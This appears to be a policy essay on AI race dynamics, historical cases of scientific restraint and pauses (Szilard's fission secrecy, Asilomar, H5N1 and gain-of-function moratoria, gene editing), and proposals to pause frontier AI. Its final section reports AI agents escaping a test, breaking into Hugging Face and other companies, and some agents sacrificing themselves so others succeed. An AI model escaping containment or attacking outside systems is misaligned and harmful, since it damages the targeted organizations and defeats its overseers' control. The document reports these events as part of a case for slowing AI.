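Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can just overtake it by choosing s − Δ. That would be worth s − Δ to the follower, whereas letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower holds back only if:

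s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ / e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent, and at 0.3 it falls to zero. If the teams are tied, any enmity reduces safety to zero.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to narrow the leader's margin. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. *Racing to the precipice* also reports that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another, which surprised its authors. Teams have a reason to cut corners if they learn they are evenly matched, though they may relax if the gap turns out to be large.

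The model supports the fear that a careful developer will lose to a careless one. But in the model, each team makes a single choice and can't respond to what the others do, and precautions only slow a team down.

### When companies would stop if others did

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two companies that can each see, sooner or later, whether the other has stopped.

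In their model, stopping is permanent, and each company may suspect that the other would never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both stable, meaning neither company could do better by changing course alone. If trust is high, two rational companies are unlikely to race forever. Detecting a rival's stop faster usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can do harm at first, because each company is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

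Companies can also slow down and speed up again, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two that can do so while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is stable but lasting joint restraint, or pacing, is not. If it is moderate, both are stable. If it is high, pacing is stable but racing is not. The companies in the model care only about profits, so real companies that also cared about the public would find pacing easier. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

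Some models of governments give similar results. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that a moratorium on superintelligence benefits two rival states if both consider a loss of control bad enough compared with the prize for winning. They also find a case in which the leading state pauses and the weaker one races, hoping to overtake it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead finds that rivals race however large the shared disaster would be.

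These models can give different results because a shared disaster deters a player only if that player's restraint makes the disaster less likely. If a rival is going to launch an equally dangerous system anyway, stopping gives up the prize without avoiding the disaster. Each side's choice therefore depends heavily on what it expects the other to do.

### How belief in a race can cause one

Suppose two companies each value both stopping at 3, racing alone at 2, both racing at 1, and stopping alone at 0. Let p be the chance that the other company stops. Stopping is then worth 3p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A company should stop if p is more than one half.

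If each company thinks the other has a 60 percent chance of stopping, both stop. If each puts that chance at 40 percent, both race, and each concludes that it was right about the other. The technology is the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the companies' beliefs about each other.

The result changes if racing alone is worth 4. Racing is then worth 1 + 3p, which is always more than the 3p from stopping, so each company races whatever it believes about the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both companies would be better off if both stopped, but each gains by racing. People who favor racing often assume that AI is like this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that assumption and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) adds that if artificial general intelligence becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough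 powerful competitors believed it was.

The Manhattan Project shows how strong such a belief can be. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of that year and was the only scientist to resign because the German threat no longer justified the project.

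### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

The physicists' earlier attempt to prevent a race came very close to working. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed it from letters and interviews. In 1935, four years before anyone knew of a suitable element for a chain reaction, Leo Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that people would think it premature to act until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent.

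In January 1939 physicists learned that neutrons could split uranium, which would make Szilard's chain reaction possible if each split released enough new neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep the work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the possibility was real.

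On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and said he might send a cable if physicists decided to hold back publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea.

By mid-March both groups had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard later said he had little doubt that "the world was headed for grief", according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia on March 15. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day, but Fermi agreed to ask the journal to delay them because he would accept a majority vote. Then the French published their own finding. Fermi thought no secret was left to keep.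 Szilard answered that the crucial number, how many neutrons each split releases, was still unpublished.

On March 31 Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Szilard's, cabled the French a detailed plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was clearly safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support. A group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted it would work.

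Joliot's group replied around April 5 that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported on the Washington group's work. Szilard explained that this work concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron. Joliot answered that he thought they should publish.

The French had other reasons. They believed in open science, and they thought a bomb was many years away. They hoped to develop nuclear power, and they needed to be first in order to attract money. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they could hardly believe everyone would obey it. Joliot wrote to Szilard on April 19 that he agreed with the principle, but that an agreement would have to cover every laboratory able to do the work.

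According to Weart, only Joliot's and Fermi's groups were doing the experiment, although both men believed that physicists everywhere were doing it. The argument that the work was inevitable was largely false when Joliot acted on it, but his decision to publish helped make it true. On April 22 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

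### The withheld graphite measurement

Szilard tried again in 1940, after the war had begun. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard this time. Louis Turner of Princeton also held back a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element, later called plutonium, suitable for bombs.

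In June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published research that was a step towards plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee decided which to withhold, and Breit promised the authors that it would eventually publish their work with its original date and give them credit. Within weeks he had stopped all sensitive publication on fission in the United States. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary.

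Weart suggested that publishing the figure for carbon's neutron absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured graphite in January 1941, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, but they never got enough of it.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives a different explanation. The best German graphite contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron within months. In February 1942 the German army concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible, and the coke needed to make graphite was also very scarce. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania.

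The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that pure carbon was suitable, but they would still have had nowhere to get it. So the secrecy probably made less difference than Weart thought. It also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

### Valuable technologies that people held back

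The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which people had strong incentives to pursue a technology but held back. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three. The table gives the estimates from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
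| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, accidents, and local protests that grew into national movements |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards get the blame for harm but little credit for speed |

These figures are very rough. For the vaccine trials, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives only "many thousands of lives" and billions or trillions of dollars. The value of geoengineering also depends on whether it works safely. Nobody has shown that it does, partly because opponents stopped the experiments.

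AI Impacts is least sure about who could have captured the value. A vaccine maker that finished two months earlier would have saved many people but might not have sold many more doses. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone nearby, including those who buy their electricity elsewhere. The incentive for any one company or government may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. The cases show that societies can give up something very valuable, but they are weaker evidence that a company would give up large profits.

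Limiting the use of nuclear power also slowed its development. Early plants became cheaper as engineers built more of them, but after about 1970 regulation and protest reduced construction, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn. Restraint can therefore reinforce itself, because an undeveloped technology stays expensive and unproven, which discourages people from using it.

Maas's list is longer and more varied. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, and treaties ended the weather-control programs of the Vietnam era. Nobody built Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because weapons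 that were never built get little attention.

He also acknowledges that motives are hard to untangle. Some projects ended because of cost, infighting or a belief that they would not work, and only a few because of moral concerns or fear of the risks. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) finds that organizations also often drop ordinary AI systems, or never build them, for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as poor data, high costs or a change of priorities. A project that ended because it was too expensive is weak evidence that people would give up one that was making them rich, but it does show that not everything possible gets built.

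### The Soviet biological weapons program

The strongest evidence for the claim that nobody can verify restraint comes from biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft and signed the treaty but secretly expanded its own program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the program in 1992.

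A treaty without inspections had failed to stop a determined government, and the Soviet program stayed secret for more than a decade. Yet the United States did not resume its own biological weapons program. It already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones, so its restraint didn't depend on Soviet honesty. A country that would be in serious danger if its rival cheated needs much better evidence that its rival is complying.

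Evidence that others are holding back is sometimes available. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. So whether anyone can verify restraint depends on which activities people agree to stop.

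### Which kinds of restraint hold

Restraint is easiest to sustain when nobody stands to make a fortune by breaking it, which helps explain why it has lasted in geoengineering. It is much harder to sustain in AI, where companies expect to keep much of the value they create. AI also has no obvious substitute, whereas the United States could do without biological weapons because it had nuclear ones.

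It also helps if a few people control something that everyone else needs. Breit succeeded in 1940 because a few editors handled nearly all important American physics papers, and because he protected the authors' claims to credit. Szilard's 1939 plan needed every capable laboratory to agree, so one refusal was enough to end it. AI research as a whole resembles Szilard's situation, but training the most capable models is closer to Breit's, as long as it takes enormous data centers that only a few companies can afford.

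Other people must also be able to notice a breach in time. Anyone can see a nuclear power plant being built, but AI Impacts points out that a data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. The harm a single breach could do matters too. Two nuclear plants produce roughly twice as much waste as one, so a rule that stops most plants prevents most of the harm. If a single AI system could endanger the world, a rule that stopped nine out of ten developers might only delay the disaster.

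Given this record, a permanent, worldwide refusal to build advanced AI looks unlikely, but a delay among the few leading companies is more plausible. A company that stops alone may achieve little, or may raise the risk if it really is safer than its rivals. It can avoid this by promising to stop if named rivals also stop, and by letting outsiders check that it keeps the promise. Joliot never received such an offer from anyone he thought could carry it out.

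## Setting the terms of a pause

When Frédéric Joliot turned down Szilard's plan for secrecy in 1939, one of his complaints was that an agreement would have to cover every laboratory able to do the work. Anyone who proposes a pause has to settle that question and five others, roughly in this order:

1. What exactly stops? A rule can list materials, such as particular viruses, or describe a result, such as any virus that spreads easily and kills many people. A list is simple to apply but omits anything new. A rule about results covers new cases, but someone has to predict how an experiment will turn out.
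2. Who has to stop? Scientists can promise only for themselves. A funding agency can bind the people it pays, and a government can bind everyone in its territory.
3. What triggers the pause? It may be an accident, a new discovery or a threshold that people agreed on earlier.
4. What will people do with the time, and who will pay for it?
5. How will anyone check that the work has stopped?
6. What ends the pause? A date can arrive before anyone has learned anything, while a condition may never be met.

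Biologists have made these choices several times since 1974, so there is some evidence about which terms work.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Berg paused the work because he could not be sure that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

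By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Worried scientists wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Berg for advice. In July 1974 his committee published an open letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

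- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, if such bacteria did not already have it
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or other hosts

The committee asked only for careful thought about a third kind of experiment, joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. The deferral would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee also called for an international meeting early the next year. Cohen and Boyer were among the 11 signers, so the request would restrict some of the people who made it. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone complied.

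About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Most agreed that recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, ranging from laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking at work to air locks and showers on the way out. Some experiments still had to wait, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Precautions would be strictest at first and change as people learned more.

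The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned these ideas into detailed rules in mid-1976. The rules assigned each experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could hardly live outside a laboratory. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside, and at EK3 researchers also had to confirm that the bacteria were safe by feeding them to animals.

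NIH soon loosened its rules. In June 1977 experts at a workshop agreed that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, NIH lowered many of the required containment levels in December 1978 and let anyone propose further changes, which it then made about every three months. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of studies, according to Judith Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982). By 1983 researchers had made millions of recombinant clones, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard.

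The rules bound only institutions with federal funding, though companies complied voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none became law.

A few cities made their own rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed in February 1977. Involving the public therefore does not have to make a pause much longer or lead to a ban.

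Critics of Asilomar mainly object that the scientists chose the questions. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* points out that the organizers kept biosecurity and ethics off the agenda, and that participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess it. When companies later planted modified crops, opponents responded with lawsuits, boycotts and the destruction of test plots. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that this kind of self-regulation can win acceptance in the short run but has eventually produced distrust.

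A narrow agenda probably helped the scientists reach agreement in four days, but they had no plan for the questions they left out. In June 1982, for example, NIH's advisory committee declined to forbid the use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons because the Biological Weapons Convention already banned such weapons, though the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

### The flu researchers' pause of 2012

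H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altering it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in humans. The teams wanted to know what it would take for the virus to cause a pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape or that terrorists would copy the work.

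On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. Michael Osterholm, a member of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, welcomed it but called 60 days "overambitious" for an international plan, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. The pause lasted a year.

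*Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) restated the aims of the pause, which were to explain the benefits of the work, describe the researchers' safety measures, and give governments time to review their policies. Researchers and governments could do all of this without finding out whether the benefits justified the risks. When the researchers ended the pause in January 2013, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright objected that nobody had independently assessed the benefits or the risks (CIDRAP, *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, 2013).

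The researchers said that some countries had met the aims and others were close. The United States had not finished its rules, so Kawaoka had to wait. Fouchier planned to restart, within weeks, the part of his work that NIH did not fund.

### The US funding pause of 2014

In 2014 American government laboratories reported several accidents, including one with anthrax and one with bird flu. None involved viruses that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous, but the accidents led to a second pause. On October 17 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for research likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding for such work to pause it voluntarily. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy, which officials hoped to do in less than a year.

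Some of the first letters stopped work that few people were worried about. KBIA's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that one researcher had to stop projects that included tracking circulating flu viruses. During an outbreak, the pause also kept another researcher, Kanta Subbarao, from adapting the MERS virus to infect small animals so that scientists could test drugs on them.

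NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, according to ASPR, an office of the US health department. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the final number was 21, and that 10 of these projects later received exemptions. Under the terms of the pause, the head of the funding agency could exempt a project only after finding that the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Since nearly half the projects received exemptions, either the pause defined the research it covered too widely or officials applied the exemption test generously.

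The pause lasted 38 months. Officials had allowed six months for expert advice and three for writing the policy, but each stage took about 19 months. The advisers used the time, and had a contractor's 1,000-page analysis of risks and benefits.

The policy that replaced the pause in December 2017 covered work on any pathogen if researchers expected the result to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. A panel in the health department judged each project by eight criteria. For example, there had to be no safer way to answer the research question, and the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, calls this last requirement the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important. If a pathogen would never arise in nature, studying it brings little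 benefit, and the laboratory that makes it is the only likely source of an outbreak.

The panel reviewed only four projects in seven years. It approved two with changes, a third received money only for its less dangerous parts, and the fourth was rejected. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein thinks that either these staff misunderstood the definition or most of this research was escaping review. The policy did not cover privately funded work.

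### American policy since May 2025

A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, a White House order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service. PolicyRisk explains that the order also required agencies to suspend the "dangerous gain-of-function research" they were funding in the United States, at least until the new policy was complete.

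The government released the policy on July 28, 2026, nearly 11 months late. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, had told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) explains that the policy looks at the possible consequences of research instead of relying on a short list of pathogens. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes a ban on federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research and independent assessments of other risky projects. The suspension was supposed to last about four months but ended in a funding ban.

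### Heritable gene editing

CRISPR, a method of cutting and altering DNA precisely, made it much easier to edit human embryos. These edits can affect every cell in the resulting child, who can pass them on. In spring 2015, a group that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, both signers of the 1974 letter, called for a worldwide moratorium on making heritable changes. The group had met in Napa, California, that January, according to *Limits of Responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2015).

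In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. But nobody had the job of deciding whether either condition had been met.

In 2017 the US national academies listed strict criteria under which trials of heritable gene editing might be acceptable. He Jiankui, an American-trained scientist in Shenzhen, treated them as a checklist and judged that he had met them. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Several American scientists had known of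 his plans and disapproved, but had no agreed place to report them.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, proposed more definite terms in *Nature*. Countries would agree not to allow births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years, while laboratory research continued. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, and found broad agreement among its own people. Some scientists who condemned He's experiment still preferred regulation to a moratorium, partly because they thought one would be hard to lift.

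Governments did not adopt the proposal together, but many have their own bans. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, although five of the 75 allowed exceptions. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of this. The organizers of a third summit, held in London in 2023, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", and three gene-therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025. That year an American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe.

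He Jiankui's breach did not start a rush of imitators. It also harmed only a few people directly, because an edited gene passes only from parent to child, but one breach of a ban on mirror bacteria could affect everyone.

### The cases compared

| Choice | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | H5N1 flu, 2012–13 | US virus funding, 2014–17 | Heritable editing, since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two kinds of experiment | Making H5N1 spread more easily among mammals | New money for making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Births from edited embryos, but not laboratory research |
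| Who had to stop | Scientists everywhere, voluntarily | Flu researchers, voluntarily | Anyone seeking federal money | Scientists by custom, and by law in many countries |
| Trigger | A new technique | Two papers on altered viruses | Laboratory accidents | A new technique |
| Use of the time | Designing containment | Discussing benefits and safety measures | Risk study, expert advice and a new policy | Summits and expert reports |
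| How anyone checked | A small field whose members knew one another | Researchers' word | Agencies reviewed grants | National regulators, but no international body |
| What ended it | The Asilomar meeting, after 7 months | The researchers' own declaration, after 12 months | A new policy, after 38 months | Nothing yet |

The shortest pause, on recombinant DNA research, had a meeting scheduled from the start, and the scientists who wanted to resume did much of the safety work themselves. Ending the funding pause depended on officials who lost little if they were late. Recombinant DNA may also have been an easier case, since it turned out much less dangerous than people had feared.

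An exit condition works better if it names who will decide whether it has been met, and by what date. The terms should also cover what happens if that date passes without a decision. If work restarts automatically, researchers who want to continue have a reason to delay the decision, and if it stays stopped, their opponents do. A reasonable compromise is to extend the pause once, for a short time, while an outside body decides.

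### Developing the protection first

People can get some of the benefit of a pause through differential technological development, Bostrom's proposal to develop protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

Suppose a method of making dangerous germs will arrive in ten years and a good defence in 15, and each year in between carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The total chance over those five years is about 10 percent. Delaying the method by two years would cut it to about 6 percent, and so would speeding up the defence by two years. Doing both would leave one dangerous year and a 2 percent chance. Speeding up the defence is often easier, because nobody has to give up their research.

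The protection can be a defence such as a vaccine, a change that makes the technology itself safer, or a substitute that provides the same benefit, like the chemicals that replaced CFCs.

The Asilomar scientists realized that biologists could build bacteria unable to survive outside a laboratory, and thought this could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They wanted anyone copying DNA from mammals or birds to wait for such bacteria, and agreed to share the new strains freely. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama built the first strain that met the EK2 standard, and NIH approved it in 1976. Researchers who wanted to do the delayed experiments had a strong reason to support the development of these strains.

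It can be hard to agree on which research is protective. Kawaoka and Fouchier thought their ferret experiments would help countries evaluate vaccines and decide which bird outbreaks to fight hardest. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, said in 2017 that viruses made in such experiments had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness" and might cause an accidental pandemic. One useful test is whether the protection requires someone to make the dangerous thing first. Building vaccine factories and tracking wild viruses don't require this, so they are safer investments than the ferret experiments. But changing the order of development can't replace a ban on technologies whose dangers have no adequate protection in sight.

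### How pauses fail

The table lists the main ways a pause can fail and what people are likely to notice first.

| Failure | Early sign | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| No usable exit condition | Supporters of the pause disagree about what would end it | Name a test, a person to apply it and a date |
| Scope too wide | Many requests for exemptions come from people doing ordinary work | Redefine the pause around the result people fear |
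| Scope too narrow | Reviewers see hardly any projects, or researchers redesign theirs to fall just outside the rule | Have outsiders check a sample of the excluded projects |
| One defector | A capable researcher asks colleagues privately about a forbidden step | Provide a confidential place to report it |
| Work moves elsewhere | Laboratories or private funders appear where the rule does not apply | Bring in the other places able to do the work before starting |
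| Time left unused | Months pass and nobody has staff or money for the safety work | Fund that work before the pause begins |

A rule about expected results can be too narrow if researchers predict the results wrongly. NIH dealt with this problem when it funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It decided that the 2014 pause did not cover the grant, but required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. Epstein notes that NIH had to use its judgment in deciding what the rules covered, and that decision was later bitterly disputed in Congress. A measurable limit like the one in the grant gives researchers a definite point at which to stop, though it still requires judgment and someone independent to check the measurements.

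The case of He Jiankui shows why people need somewhere to report a breach. In 2021 advisers to the World Health Organization recommended a confidential way to report illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe gene editing. This can work only if colleagues learn about a planned breach early, as some of He's did.

Work can also move abroad. In 2016 a team led by John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy with DNA from three people. The technique, which replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, was effectively barred in the United States, so the team had transferred the embryo in Mexico.

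A pause can be worth keeping even if some of the work might move elsewhere. Suppose that work done elsewhere is three times as risky as the work it replaces. If a tenth of the paused work moves, the total risk still falls by 70 percent, but if more than a third moves, the total risk rises.

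## Judging the proposals to slow AI

Governments paid for most of the research that biologists paused, so a funding agency could enforce the terms of the pause. Private companies build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and they compete to be first. Since 2023, people have proposed several ways to stop or slow these companies, and some proposals would stop far more than others.

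### Calls to stop, 2023 to 2025

The best-known early proposal was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers to humanity. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter said the pause should be verifiable and that governments should impose it if companies refused, but it did not explain how anyone would verify it, as Fortune (2023) noted.

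The proposed pause was narrower than many people assumed. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) said that other AI research could continue and that people could keep using products already on sale. It also described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", while the letter itself said "more powerful". These are different tests because a smaller model might perform better than GPT-4. OpenAI also had not published GPT-4's size.

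No leading company announced a pause during the six months. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, started the AI company xAI the same year.

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates. One signer stressed in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

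The statement has the same weakness as the 2015 gene-editing summit's demand for "broad societal consensus". Nobody has the job of deciding when scientists agree or the public is willing. The statement also does not identify which research leads to superintelligence, so a company could support the ban and keep developing its next model.

Treaty drafts were meant to fill these gaps. One draft, which Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project calls "Plan S" in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and bans research that leads toward superintelligence. Members would check on one another by tracking AI chips and how they are used. People could keep using existing AI. Tracking chips makes sense because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of them. No government has adopted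 the draft.

### What changed by 2026

In 2026, AI began to speed up AI research, and AI agents attacked real companies. These developments persuaded people inside the AI companies that they might have to slow down.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts that the company's staff used chatbots for short pieces of code from 2023 to 2025, and later used coding agents that could write whole files. On June 4, 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code. Anthropic feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones.

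In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face and other companies. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the agents had acted like a fanatical group, with some sacrificing themselves so that others could succeed. The economic damage was small, but he worried that agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their own models had also hacked outside organizations, so one company's carelessness does not explain the problem.

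On November 5, outsiders got better evidence about the speed of research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen by about a fifth without AI's help, instead of doubling.

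Anthropic employees using its best internal model gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a company does not advance 12 times as fast just because each person finishes tasks 12 times as fast.

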